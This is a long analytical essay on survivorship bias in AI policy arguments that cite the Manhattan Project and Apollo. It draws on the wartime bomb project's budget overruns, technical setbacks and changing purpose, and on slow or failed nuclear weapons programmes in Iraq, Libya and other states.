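# Survivorship bias in citing the Manhattan Project and Apollo as models for AI projects

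## Why AI proposals cite the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and how survivorship bias distorts the comparison

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that produced the first atomic bombs in 1945, during the Second World War. Apollo was the civilian American programme that first landed people on the Moon, in 1969. Both were very expensive and both reached their goals, and politicians have since cited them as proof of what a determined government can do. People who want the United States to start a state programme in artificial intelligence (AI) now cite them often. The comparison suffers from survivorship bias, the error of judging a kind of undertaking only from the cases that succeeded and stayed visible. Governments have started many other large technical programmes, and few people could name the ones that failed.

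A megaproject costs roughly a billion dollars or more and usually takes years and many organisations. A crash programme is a project to which a government gives exceptional money and priority so that it reaches its goal as fast as possible. The Manhattan Project and Apollo were both, but a megaproject such as a railway tunnel can be built without urgency.

### What the speakers want from the precedents

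On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on relations with China, recommended that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. This was the first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), which all 12 commissioners voted for. The commission also asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, with funding to match, and to have the defence secretary give the AI supply chain a "DX" rating, the top priority for defence orders. The commissioners used the Manhattan Project as a precedent for sustained funding and priority on orders, but their recommendation set no budget or deadline.

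Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea to his colleagues, told Axios (2025) that the Manhattan Project and Apollo "were all contracts with industry" and that an AGI project would have to work the same way. He also wanted to move quickly, arguing that the United States should assume Chinese progress could surprise it at any time.

In February 2025, three weeks after becoming energy secretary, Chris Wright told reporters outside J. Robert Oppenheimer's old house in Los Alamos that "AI is the next Manhattan Project". Laskey reported in *DOE Secretary Chris Wright Describes AI As ‘The Next Manhattan Project’* that Wright stressed that the original came together in two and a half years, and credited it with ending the war and setting the country up to win the Cold War. He also called it a "moonshot", mixing the two precedents. In the Department of Energy's *Secretary Wright Emphasizes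 Importance of AI Leadership, Nuclear Modernization* (2025), he called it the greatest concerted scientific and engineering effort in history.

By the end of that week Wright was at Oak Ridge, where a wartime plant had enriched uranium for the bomb. "We're at the start of Manhattan Project 2," he said there. The radio station WPLN reported the remark along with his plan to promote nuclear energy at the site, mainly to power AI. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's staff account, *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*, treats the comparison as one of urgency, which is surely part of it. But Wright's department grew out of the Manhattan Project, as did the laboratories on his tour, so he was also telling them that they had done this before and using the precedent as proof that the state can carry out such a project.

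In November 2025, President Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order for a national effort to apply AI to science, "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order also borrows the project's central direction by having the Department of Energy run one integrated computing platform while the president's science adviser coordinates the other agencies. McKenzie (2025), in *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI*, reported that Energy Secretary Chris Wright likened the mission to both the Manhattan Project and Apollo, and that the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, called it the largest marshalling of federal science since Apollo.

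Trump's Genesis Mission order did not copy the funding of the Manhattan Project or Apollo. McKenzie noted that it committed no money, and the phrase "subject to available appropriations" appears in it six times. By July 2026 officials had chosen nearly 300 projects from applicants in all 50 states, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). That looks more like a large research competition than a project with a single goal, such as building a bomb or landing on the Moon.

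Some supporters of a giant AI programme prefer Apollo to the Manhattan Project as a model. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) makes this case. It is by Matt Chessen, a former diplomat at the research organisation RAND, and Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They think secrecy and military control would wreck public trust in AI, and they cite nuclear power as a warning. By their count it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet the public never forgave its association with the bomb. They also fear that a Manhattan-style race would depend mainly on building power plants and data centres, at which China excels. They describe Apollo as an open, civilian programme that spread skills and technology through the whole economy.

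So they want a programme that would, among other things, teach people to use AI, help small businesses adopt it, pay for safety research and unfashionable technical approaches, expand energy supply and keep diplomacy with China going. They take legitimacy and scale from Apollo. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each consumed about 0.4 percent of American GDP a year, they write, which would be $100 billion a year today. They fault the Manhattan Project for its narrowness, but Apollo also had a single defining goal. Their programme has many strands and no equivalent of a Moon landing, so it does not much resemble Apollo.

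### Objections to the analogy

People have long cited the Manhattan Project and Apollo as models for other work. Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, observed that someone called for a new Manhattan Project almost every week, for cancer, AIDS or solar power. Richard Nixon had invoked both precedents for energy forty years earlier. Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, considers the original a near-miracle and objects to treating it as a general model for applied science.

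Martin and Halina's *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* makes the fullest case against the AI comparison, responding to calls in the late 2010s for a Manhattan Project for AI. They write that people who invoke such episodes hope to borrow their "implications of success." They list the wartime project's advantages. Physicists had done the hard science before 1942. The engineering problem was enormous but clear, and after the first test explosion everyone involved knew that they had succeeded. Refugees from Europe had given the United States an unusual concentration of experts, and the war allowed the government to conscript them. Money was nearly unlimited. The people doing the work were terrified that Germany would get there first.

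Martin and Halina's claim that AI lacked both understood principles and funding now looks dated. By 2025, Chessen and Martell could describe AI development as following scaling laws, regularities by which models improve predictably as developers add computing power and data. That makes progress look much more like a problem of engineering and money than it did before. Martin and Halina's point about a clear endpoint has held up better. The commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, but in the same sentence required them to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. AI might meet the first standard years before the second.

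The objections from autumn 2026 are more about politics than technique. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), the nuclear policy scholar Rebecca Gibbons reports that the comparison with nuclear weapons has prevailed over more than fifty other analogies for AI. She names three parts of it that analysts have examined too little: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. She finds the analogy useful up to a point on command. An American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the head of an AI company can likewise make a decision that affects millions, but the harm from a released model comes later, through whoever chooses to misuse it. She concludes that the government needs room and time to deal with such threats, which is hard to reconcile with a call to race.

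The historian Adam Tooze attacked the comparison in the *Financial Times* on 2 October 2026, in a column that the newspaper *Al Bayan* carried in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (2026) ("AI is not the new Manhattan Project"). He argues that the analogy offers urgency, drama and reassurance, but also hides who is in charge. He contrasts the Manhattan Project, which he sees as state industrial policy in its purest form, with AI, which came out of private companies and the logic of search engines and advertising and now runs on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". *Likening Trump’s AI mission to the Manhattan Project is sadly mistaken* (Zhang, 2025) had made a similar point about the Genesis Mission, arguing that Washington took the land, hired the scientists and controlled the patents in the 1940s but now waits in line like any other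 customer.

Zhang treats the Manhattan Project as an example of state ownership, while Kuiken treats it as an example of contracting. Both are partly right, since firms such as DuPont did much of the work under federal control. The precedent is so broad that people can cite it to support nearly any arrangement they already prefer.

Other critics object to the goal. Tegmark (2024) answered the commission within a day in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, calling an AGI race "a suicide race" because nobody knows how to control a system that is smarter than its makers. In 2025, a contributor to ZNetwork, a left-wing site, cited President Truman's description of the Manhattan Project as "the greatest scientific gamble in history" and took it as a warning about secrecy and science serving state power. These are serious arguments, but they are separate from survivorship bias, because if Tegmark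 is right, a project certain to reach AGI would be worse than one likely to fail.

Tooze (2026) comes closest to describing survivorship bias in his newsletter *Against historic normalization*. He writes that people who are uncertain about the present turn to history and find a story with a tacitly comforting end. He doubts that they would turn so easily to one that ended in a nightmare.

### How survivorship bias works

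A hypothetical country has run 100 crash programmes, of which 20 succeeded. People remember half of the successes, because these left monuments and films, but only 5 percent of the failures.

| | Remembered | Forgotten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeded | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Failed | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Total | 14 | 86 | 100 |

Of the 14 remembered programmes, 10 succeeded, or 71 percent. Among all programmes, including the forgotten ones, the success rate was 20 percent. The accounts of the remembered programmes are accurate, but the failures were more likely to be forgotten.

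The size of the distortion depends on how much better people remember successes than failures. Here they remember 50 percent of successes and 5 percent of failures, a ratio of ten to one. The true odds of success are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4, so the remembered odds are ten times higher, or 10 to 4. With the same ratio, a true success rate of 50 percent would look like 91 percent, and one of 5 percent would look like 34 percent. Estimating the true rate from remembered cases requires knowing that ratio, which can't be determined from those cases alone. The bias can also run the other way if people remember a few notorious disasters better than quiet successes.

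Choosing examples for a speech distorts the comparison more than memory does. Someone looking for two triumphs to cite will find them whether the country succeeds at 5 percent of its programmes or at 90 percent. The Manhattan Project and Apollo therefore show that a crash programme can work, which is worth knowing, especially when answering anyone who thinks governments are incapable of such things. But they are almost no evidence of how often crash programmes work.

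A second distortion may matter more for AI policy. People who study only the successes find urgency, lavish funding and a strong central authority, and may credit these for the success even if the failures had them just as often. Suppose that in the invented country, 15 of the 20 successes and 60 of the 80 failures had top national priority. Programmes with top priority then succeeded 15 times in 75, and those without it 5 times in 25. Both rates are 20 percent, so priority made no difference, but people can't see this because they have forgotten the failures.

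### Four meanings of success

So far "success" has had one loose meaning. It has at least four, and a project can manage one without the others:

- It reaches its technical goal: the bomb explodes, or the crew lands.
- It keeps to its budget.
- It keeps to its schedule.
- It turns out to be worth what it cost, counting any harm it did and what else the money and people could have achieved.

A cost overrun is the amount by which actual cost exceeds estimated cost, usually adjusted for inflation and expressed as a percentage of the estimate. The estimate used for the comparison is called the baseline, and the choice of baseline can greatly change the size of the overrun. Suppose a programme's backers first estimate its cost at $10 billion, a legislature approves a budget of $16 billion, and the final cost is $20 billion. The overrun is 100 percent if the baseline is the first estimate, but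 only 25 percent if it is the approved budget.

Schedules have the same problem. Wright gives the Manhattan Project two and a half years. Martin and Halina count three years from 1942, while Wellerstein counts about six from the table-top experiments of 1939. An AI planner who copied Wright's number would leave out the years in which scientists discovered that a bomb was possible. Cost estimates vary too. Martin and Halina convert the project's total cost of $2 billion to about $30 billion in modern money, while Chessen and Martell use share of GDP and get $100 billion per year.

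Worth is the hardest of the four to settle. Martin and Halina remark that most people call the Manhattan Project a success, but that this is straightforward only if the test is "gadget production". The bombs killed civilians over the objections of many of the scientists, and an arms race followed. Wright's verdict that the project saved American lives and helped win the Cold War is also a judgement about worth, and people who agree on every technical fact can still disagree about it.

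None of this shows that an AI programme would be a mistake, since there are other arguments for one. The commission's worry about China, for example, does not depend on how often crash programmes work. Analogies also have uses other than prediction. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 studies and finds that researchers use nuclear history as a source of concepts, warnings about what not to do, and courage to discuss radical options. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be closely alike. Hatz also repeats a caution from earlier researchers about learning from a single case in a record that may itself be skewed.

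A programme with low odds of success can also be worth funding. If failure costs only the money spent, a $100 billion programme with a 20 percent chance of success breaks even on average when success is worth $500 billion. With a 5 percent chance, success would need to be worth $2 trillion. Many advocates of AGI would value success at far more than $500 billion.

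## The Manhattan Project: its budget, its technical failures and its changing purpose

The Manhattan Project produced a working bomb, but it cost about five times what its leaders had told the president it would, ran behind their schedule, and ended in attacks on Japan, although the country they had feared was Germany. People who call for a new Manhattan Project rarely mention these facts.

### How $20 million became $2 billion

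In July 1941 the British government's MAUD Committee reported that a uranium bomb was feasible and estimated that a plant able to make ten a year would cost $20 million. Ord calculates in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022) that the American plants for the job cost more than 40 times that. In November 1941 an American committee under the physicist Arthur Compton estimated that separating the uranium would cost $50 million to $100 million, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*.

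General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers learned in September 1942 that he would run the project. He recalled in his memoir, excerpted by the blog Isegoria in *It was much less than our total over-all spending in a normal week* (2025), that nobody then expected its total cost to reach $100 million. Three months later Vannevar Bush, the engineer in charge of the government's wartime research, put the total at "the serious figure of $400,000,000" in a letter to President Roosevelt (National Security Archive, 1942). Roosevelt approved $500 million by the end of the year.

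| Date | Estimate | What it covered | Actual cost as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 1941 | $20 million | A plant for ten uranium bombs a year | More than 40 |
| November 1941 | $50–100 million | Separating uranium | About 9 to 17 |
| September 1942 | Under $100 million | Whole project | More than 20 |
| 16 December 1942 | $400 million | Whole project | 5 |
| Late December 1942 | $500 million (approved) | Whole project | 4 |

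The first two rows use the uranium plants' cost of about $870 million for comparison, and the rest use the usual round figure of $2 billion. Ord counts $1.83 billion up to August 1945, including $76 million for adapting bombers and training their crews. All these figures are in dollars of the day, so adjusting for wartime inflation would lower the multiples a little.

Wellerstein describes the final cost as five times the original estimate, an overrun of 400 percent. Bush's $400 million is the fairest baseline, although lower estimates had already circulated for more than a year. Restricted Data's *Origins of the Nuclear Black Budget* (2011) explains that Bush was asking Roosevelt to move from finding out whether a bomb could be built to building one, and gave $400 million as the cost.

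Bush had little to base his estimate on. In October 1942, ten weeks before he sent it, Groves asked scientists in Chicago how accurately they knew the amount of material each bomb would need. Groves expected them to say within 25 or 50 percent, but they said within a factor of ten, which was too uncertain to price a factory. He later compared himself to a caterer told to prepare for somewhere between ten and a thousand guests.

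### Spending without a public decision

Roosevelt started the work in 1939 with $6,000 for a committee on uranium, and presidential emergency funds later paid for Bush's research organisation, as Goldberg recounts in *Big Science* (1995). By December 1942 the army was using $85 million from its construction budget. Bush wanted a further $315 million that Roosevelt could spend at his own discretion. He wrote that defending the request before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy".

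Very few people were in a position to object. Bush wrote in *Bush's Letter to Roosevelt* (1942) that he had limited policy questions to five men, including himself. Members of Congress who asked about the project got no answers. One, Albert Engel of Michigan, threatened to raise it on the House floor before he relented. Eventually the administration told a handful of politicians about the project so that they would approve more money and keep their colleagues quiet.

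Even this small group never made a single decision to spend $2 billion. Atomic Archive describes a series of commitments, each of which made the next hard to refuse. The sums also looked small beside other war spending. Ord estimates that the whole project cost about as much as nine days of the American war effort. The B-29 bomber programme cost $3 billion. Materials and workers were scarcer than money, but the project had top priority for them. By one estimate in Wellerstein's *The Manhattan Project*, it was using more than half of the army's construction labour and steel in 1943.

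Wellerstein finds it very easy to imagine that a more ordinary process, involving more officials, would have delayed or prevented the programme. If he is right, the secrecy hid the overrun and also removed the occasions when somebody might have cancelled the project because of it. A peacetime programme that must ask Congress for money every year, such as Trump's Genesis Mission, has many such occasions.

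### Several routes at once

A bomb needed either uranium-235 or plutonium. Uranium-235 makes up less than 1 percent of natural uranium and is chemically identical to the rest, so engineers had to separate it using a tiny difference in mass. American scientists had first isolated plutonium in 1941. Reactors could make it and chemists could extract it, but at first the chemists had only specks to study.

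In May 1942, nobody knew which of the five methods under study for producing bomb material would work. James Conant, Bush's deputy, warned that month that dropping some of them might mean "betting on the slower horse unconsciously". Lenfle, a management scholar, quotes him in *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (2011), a study of how the project's leaders handled such choices. The leaders built enormous plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to separate uranium by two methods, gaseous diffusion and electromagnetic separation, and reactors at Hanford, Washington, to make plutonium. The two uranium plants took about half of the project's money, while Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, took 4 percent.

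Groves also skipped the usual pilot stage. His contractors designed and built factories while scientists were still working out the processes that would run in them. "Always we assumed success long before there was any real basis for the assumption," he wrote.

By the spring of 1944, neither uranium method was enriching the material enough, and the project had missed all of its initial delivery dates. In April, Los Alamos received its first plutonium from a reactor. Until then the scientists had worked with tiny samples made in a cyclotron, a machine that accelerates particles. Atoms in the reactor plutonium split spontaneously five times as often as those in the cyclotron samples. The laboratory had put most of its effort into a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of material into another. With the new plutonium, the reaction in such a bomb would start too early and fizzle. By July everyone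 in charge accepted that a plutonium gun would never work. According to Lenfle, this left the project with plutonium but no bomb design for it, and with a gun design but no material to use in it.

Martin and Halina's point that physicists had done the hard science before 1942 therefore needs qualifying. The physicists knew by then that a bomb was possible in principle, but they learned of the property of plutonium that ruled out their main design for a plutonium bomb only after the government had paid for the reactors.

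One of the two backups that saved the project was a small group that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, had kept working on implosion, in which explosives compress the plutonium from all sides. He reorganised the whole laboratory around implosion in two weeks. Gillier and Lenfle find in *Experimenting in the Unknown* that the people doing this work lacked theory, adequate instruments and an established organisation. They settled the design only around the end of February 1945, and remained so unsure of it that Groves reluctantly agreed to use scarce plutonium on a full test, which succeeded on 16 July.

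The project's leaders had earlier passed over thermal diffusion, a method the navy was developing that could enrich uranium only slightly. In June 1944 Oppenheimer suggested using it as a first step to feed the other enrichment plants, and Groves gave a contractor 90 days to build a thermal diffusion plant. By the spring of 1945, three methods that had begun as competing options were working in sequence. Lenfle thinks this very probably saved the uranium bomb.

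Ignorance may also have helped. Ord suggests that the project's leaders might have abandoned plutonium if they had foreseen the trouble with it. Plutonium turned out to be the better route, since uranium cost about three times as much and yielded fewer bombs. The leaders also made at least one poor choice when they gave up on centrifuges, which small teams got working after the war and which became far more efficient than any method the project used.

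### Lenfle and Loch on how the project was managed

Lenfle and Loch argue in *Lost Roots* that the Manhattan Project's leaders began with a goal beyond anything then possible, tried several solutions in parallel and changed them as they learned. Textbook project management instead starts from a fixed goal and a complete plan, then proceeds in phases with a review at the end of each. Its practitioners often trace it to the Manhattan Project, but Lenfle and Loch argue that the emphasis on control came later, in the 1960s, from the Defense Department under Robert McNamara. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called “best practices” for management* (2020) quotes their remark that experienced managers react "with distaste" when they hear this history in seminars.

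The case for parallel routes is partly arithmetic. If each route has an independent 40 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 64 percent with two routes, 78 with three and 87 with four. Each added route helps less than the last, though it may cost as much. Economists at RAND who studied weapons development in the 1950s concluded that the gains fell off quickly after three or four routes. One of them, Richard Nelson, thought the approach suited cases where people knew too little to choose a route and had no time to try them one after another. When there was more time, he advised doing more research first.

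The arithmetic also depends on the routes being independent, and in early 1944 they were less independent than they appeared. The project was pursuing two materials, uranium and plutonium, but its main plan for both was a gun-type bomb. Implosion, the minor backup, made the plutonium route a real alternative.

Lenfle adds that the leaders combined methods, moved people between them and brought in a new one late, rather than just running a race and picking the winner. This is convincing as a description of what happened but weaker as a model for other projects, because it comes from a single famous success, which Lenfle chose because it was already the standard example. The approach also depended on nearly unlimited resources and on leaders with authority over the whole effort. Lenfle and Loch (2017), in *Has Megaproject management lost its way*, concede that some successes of that era may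 not be repeatable with the same methods, because huge projects had fewer interested parties to satisfy when they served "national priorities".

Still, the argument matters for anyone who cites the Manhattan Project to call for pooling a country's AI work in one programme. Groves pursued several competing technical approaches under one chain of command. Acquisition Talk draws a similar lesson for the Pentagon, whose overlapping projects in AI and other fields look wasteful only if someone already knows which will work.

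### From a German bomb to a Japanese target

The scientists who first pressed for a bomb feared that Germany would get one. Bush told Roosevelt in December 1942 that Germany was quite possibly ahead, but the German army had decided earlier that year against a major effort. The Americans did not know this, so their fear was reasonable at the time, even though Germany was not in the race that justified the expense.

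Wellerstein describes the American bomb as originally a deterrent, in case Germany built one too. As the plants were built, the people in charge came to assume that they would use the bomb whether or not the enemy had one, and their attention moved from Germany to Japan. Hardly anyone debated either change. Fewer than a dozen people had any say in wartime policy on the bomb, and Bush had told the scientists to keep out of it. Germany surrendered in May 1945, two months before the first test.

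Some scientists did object by then. On 17 July the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 others from the project signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had first heard detailed surrender terms and refused them. The petition went through James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who opposed it, and never reached Truman. In June a panel that included Oppenheimer had considered a harmless demonstration of the bomb, but reluctantly concluded that no demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender.

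The main argument for using the bomb was that an invasion would kill more people. But Szilard also recalled Byrnes saying that the government had spent two billion dollars and that Congress would want to know what the money had bought. Ord calls this a terrible reason, and possibly a case of the sunk cost fallacy, since the money was gone whatever Truman did. It is unclear how much this reasoning influenced the decision. Byrnes's remark suggests that keeping Congress out had only postponed the need to justify the spending, and that at least one powerful official thought using the bomb would make it easier to justify.

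### How close the project came to missing the war

In June 1942 Bush and Conant expected bombs in 1944. By December they expected enough material for six in the first half of 1945. The project had three bombs by that summer and used one in the July test. Wellerstein argues that with a few more months' delay, the project could easily have had no bomb ready before an invasion of Japan, or before the war ended some other way.

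The project would have failed to produce a bomb before the war ended only if both the uranium and plutonium routes had failed, which is roughly where it stood in the summer of 1944, or if everything had been delayed at once. Without enriched uranium, the United States would still have had the plutonium bombs, and without implosion it would still have had its uranium bomb in early August, though with material for only one more about every two months.

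The most likely way to lose that time was to start later. The head of the American uranium committee received the British report in 1941 and filed it without showing it to his scientists. They learned what was in it because Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist on the British side, flew over to ask why nobody had replied. If he had not gone, the army might have taken over months later than it did.

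Ord gives a reason to think the project's timing was less lucky than it looks. The United States dropped the uranium and plutonium bombs three days apart after three years of separate work on each, and he credits this partly to good forecasting and to managers who could put more money into whichever route was falling behind. That explanation seems right for the final year but fits less well with the missed deliveries of 1944. The project's managers also could not control when Japan would surrender. Historians still disagree about how far the bombs caused the surrender, so nobody can say exactly how many weeks the project had to spare.

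If the bomb had been four months late and the war had ended without it, Congress would have discovered a secret programme, five times over budget, that had taken scarce steel and labour in wartime to beat a German bomb that did not exist. This could have happened even if Groves and Oppenheimer had made all the same decisions. The plants would have worked in the end and the United States would have entered the Cold War with nuclear weapons, so it would have been unfair to call the project useless rather than late. But politicians looking for a wartime triumph would probably have cited radar or penicillin, both of which, as Goldberg notes, Bush's organisation also worked on.

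## Nuclear weapons programmes that were slow, failed or were abandoned

The Manhattan Project is the best known of many attempts to build a nuclear weapon. Bleek's *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (2017) counts 31 states that have at least explored the idea, 17 that launched a programme, and ten that acquired a weapon they could deliver. Since all of them had the same goal, their record is a better guide to how often such programmes succeed than the American success alone, though the success rate depends heavily on which attempts a researcher counts.

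### The German and Soviet programmes

Chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of the uranium nucleus, in December 1938, and within a year the German army was paying for research on it. Early in 1942 the army concluded that a bomb could not be ready in time to affect the war. It handed the work back to civilian researchers, who continued on a small budget and never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. Historians still argue over how much the physicists' mistakes and shortages each contributed to this failure. But the army's forecast was right, since even the far better funded American project did not produce a bomb until after Germany had surrendered.

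Stalin had a small group of physicists working on an atomic bomb from 1943, and made it a top priority in August 1945, after Hiroshima. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later. Soviet spies, above all the physicist Klaus Fuchs at Los Alamos, had passed on a description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device closely copied it. Historians usually estimate that espionage saved one or two years. The Soviets still had to find uranium, which was very scarce, and build the factories, which they did largely with prison labour.

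Knowing that a bomb was possible may have helped the Soviet project as much as the stolen design. The German army had turned down a bomb project and Roosevelt had approved one before anyone knew whether a bomb would work, but by August 1945 Stalin knew that it would. That month the US government also published the Smyth Report, an official history of its project that described in general terms which approaches had worked. The four years the Soviet Union then took to test a bomb are therefore a poor guide to how long a first attempt takes.

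### Hymans's comparison of 17 programmes

The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, compared 17 "dedicated" projects, in which a state's leaders had decided to build a bomb. He left out states that only explored the possibility. He timed each project from the decision until the state first tested a weapon successfully, deployed an untested one, or gave up.

Seven states launched nuclear weapons projects before 1970: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel and India. All seven succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Ten states launched projects between 1970 and the time Hymans wrote. Only three of them had succeeded by then, taking about 17 years on average.

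| State | Start | Outcome in Hymans's count | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 1970 | Abandoned | 33 |
| South Korea | 1970 | Abandoned | 8 |
| Pakistan | 1972 | Succeeded | 18 |
| South Africa | 1974 | Succeeded | 5 |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | Abandoned | 13 |
| Brazil | 1978 | Abandoned | 12 |
| North Korea | 1980 | Succeeded | 29 |
| Iraq | 1982 | Abandoned | 9 |
| Iran | 1985 | Undecided | 26 so far |
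| Syria | 2001 | Abandoned | 6 |

Most experts had expected the opposite. In 1976 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that within 10 or 15 years even comparatively non-industrial countries would not find it difficult to make a bomb. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, later put the price at a hundred million dollars (quoted in Hymans, *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*).

The average of 17 years is unreliable because it comes from only three projects, which took 5, 18 and 29 years. The fall in the success rate is harder to attribute to chance. If the ten successes had been distributed at random among the 17 projects, all seven early projects would have succeeded only about 0.6 percent of the time. But this calculation treats the projects as independent, and the early ones were not. Britain had worked on the Manhattan Project, the Soviet Union had spied on it, and China had Soviet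 help at the start.

Iran's project has stayed slow. By June 2025, 40 years after the starting date Hymans gives, Iran had not tested a weapon. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites that month.

### How leaders slow their own programmes

Hymans's explanation is how the programmes were managed. Building a bomb requires thousands of highly trained people to cooperate, think for themselves and work carefully, and a leader can't get that from them by threats and bribes. *Botching the Bomb* (2012) argues that scientists need control over how they work, and that the early programmes mostly gave it to them. The historian David Holloway, whom Hymans quotes, found that Soviet physicists kept their autonomy in the bomb project even under Stalin's police state.

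He thinks that whether leaders leave the scientists alone depends on the kind of state they run. He borrows two terms from the sociologist Max Weber. In a "legal-rational" state, rules and professional norms discourage politicians from overruling officials on technical matters. In a "neopatrimonial" state, one leader and his circle hold power, and officials expect him to interfere. A neopatrimonial ruler who badly wants a bomb will push harder, set impossible deadlines and reward flattery, which will slow his programme.

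China under Mao looks like a counterexample, since it was poor and chaotic and Mao tended to interfere, yet it tested a bomb in 1964, nine years after starting and three years ahead of its target. Hymans credits General Nie Rongzhen, who ran the project and protected his scientists from the party. Nie used to say, "As a manager, I am a servant." In 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, which sent top scientists to work on pig farms and wrecked the country's nuclear submarine project. If the bomb project had only kept to its schedule, it would probably have been wrecked too. A review by the Carnegie Endowment (2013) concluded that such projects do best with high priority, a gifted manager and political leaders who do not interfere.

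President Tito ordered the development of a Yugoslav nuclear bomb after India's test in 1974. By then, thousands of Yugoslav scientists and engineers, including several members of his original nuclear team, had left for better careers in the West. Although the state fully backed the order, almost nobody was left who could carry it out.

### Iraq and Libya

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016), which draws on archives and fieldwork, is the fullest account of the failed Iraqi and Libyan programmes. Braut-Hegghammer, a political scientist at the University of Oslo, summarised it in *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, published by War on the Rocks. She argues that rulers like Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi weaken their own institutions to stay in power, which leaves them without the means to plan a complicated project or track its progress.

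Iraq began exploring nuclear technology in the 1950s, but its dedicated weapons project dates from June 1981, when Israel bombed an unfinished reactor near Baghdad. Iraq's leading nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, was then under house arrest for objecting to the jailing of a colleague. Saddam Hussein released him and put him in charge of the project.

In 1985 Iraq's leading nuclear scientists promised Saddam Hussein a major breakthrough by 1990, without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the date. There was a lot of shouting, and they reorganised the programme, but nobody told Saddam about the delay. When they could no longer hide it, they blamed another agency, which was run by Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel. Saddam responded by giving Kamel the nuclear programme.

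Kamel was the kind of manager Hymans has in mind. In 1987 he asked the head of one technical team how long it would need to get its first machine running. The man thought two years, but was afraid to say so and said one. Kamel gave him 45 days, and in the rush the machine's most expensive part cracked during the first trial. Kamel also made scientists compete with one another and repeat work that others had finished. A former international inspector called the programme a "spectacular failure". By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq had spent $1 billion on it over ten years without producing any weapons-grade uranium.

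Iraq spent a lot of money without producing a nuclear weapon, but after adjusting for inflation it spent only about a tenth of what the Manhattan Project cost. It may have failed partly because it tried to build one cheaply with too few engineers.

Libya did much worse. Gaddafi had dismantled most of the state's institutions in the 1970s, and the country had so few scientists that managers could not fire those who did not turn up. It hired foreigners, including Egyptians, some of whom went on strike during a conflict between the two countries in 1977 and apparently won better conditions. The phones and photocopiers did not work, and Libyan scientists tried throughout the 1980s to produce centrifuges without success.

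Libya spent what Braut-Hegghammer calls enormous sums on equipment, but staff left some of it unopened because they feared the unstable electricity supply would break it. The regime later bought a complete enrichment plant from the network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani scientist who sold nuclear technology. When Gaddafi gave up the programme in 2003, inspectors found much of what he had bought still in its packing crates.

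Braut-Hegghammer and Hymans agree that both states were badly run, but they disagree about why the programmes went wrong. She finds that scientists managed them without interference most of the time, and that the rulers' main problem was ignorance. Hymans blames interference. The political scientist Gaurav Kampani in effect sided with her in his review of Hymans's book for McAllister, Chase and colleagues' *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (2013). Kampani wrote that Saddam left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987 and they achieved little, which he blamed on Jafar's own authoritarian style and Iraq's weak industry. He also asked why the same regime had managed to build missiles and chemical weapons.

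Hymans replied that Saddam had always kept the scientists under threat, but that political control became unbearable only under Kamel. If so, his explanation fits the last three or four years of the Iraqi project much better than the first six, when the scientists seem to have needed more supervision from competent people.

They also disagree about how close Iraq came. Braut-Hegghammer thinks it would most likely have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait in 1990. She notes that the programme began to make some progress after the scientists reorganised it, and that Kamel then bought equipment for it abroad. Hymans thinks the workforce was exhausted and divided by then. He suspects that Saddam had given up on the programme, because otherwise he would have waited for a bomb before starting a war. If Braut-Hegghammer is right, this was a slow programme that ran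 out of time, as the Manhattan Project might have done.

Both authors agree that after the invasion Iraq launched a crash programme to make a single bomb within months, and that Kamel wrongly told Saddam that autumn that they were on the threshold. Iraq's programme had urgency, top priority and a powerful man in charge, all features that admirers of the Manhattan Project like to cite.

### States that stopped by choice

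Early in the Cold War, Sweden's leaders planned to acquire nuclear weapons, but by the 1960s the country was a leader of the disarmament movement (Jonter, *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*, 2019). Switzerland pursued the option over much the same period. Both countries had a reason to want a bomb because they faced the Soviet Union without an alliance to protect them. *Seeking The Bomb* (Switzer, 2024), a review of a book by the political scientist Vipin Narang, reports that both were held back by domestic disagreement over whether a bomb would make them safer, rather than by technical trouble or foreign pressure.

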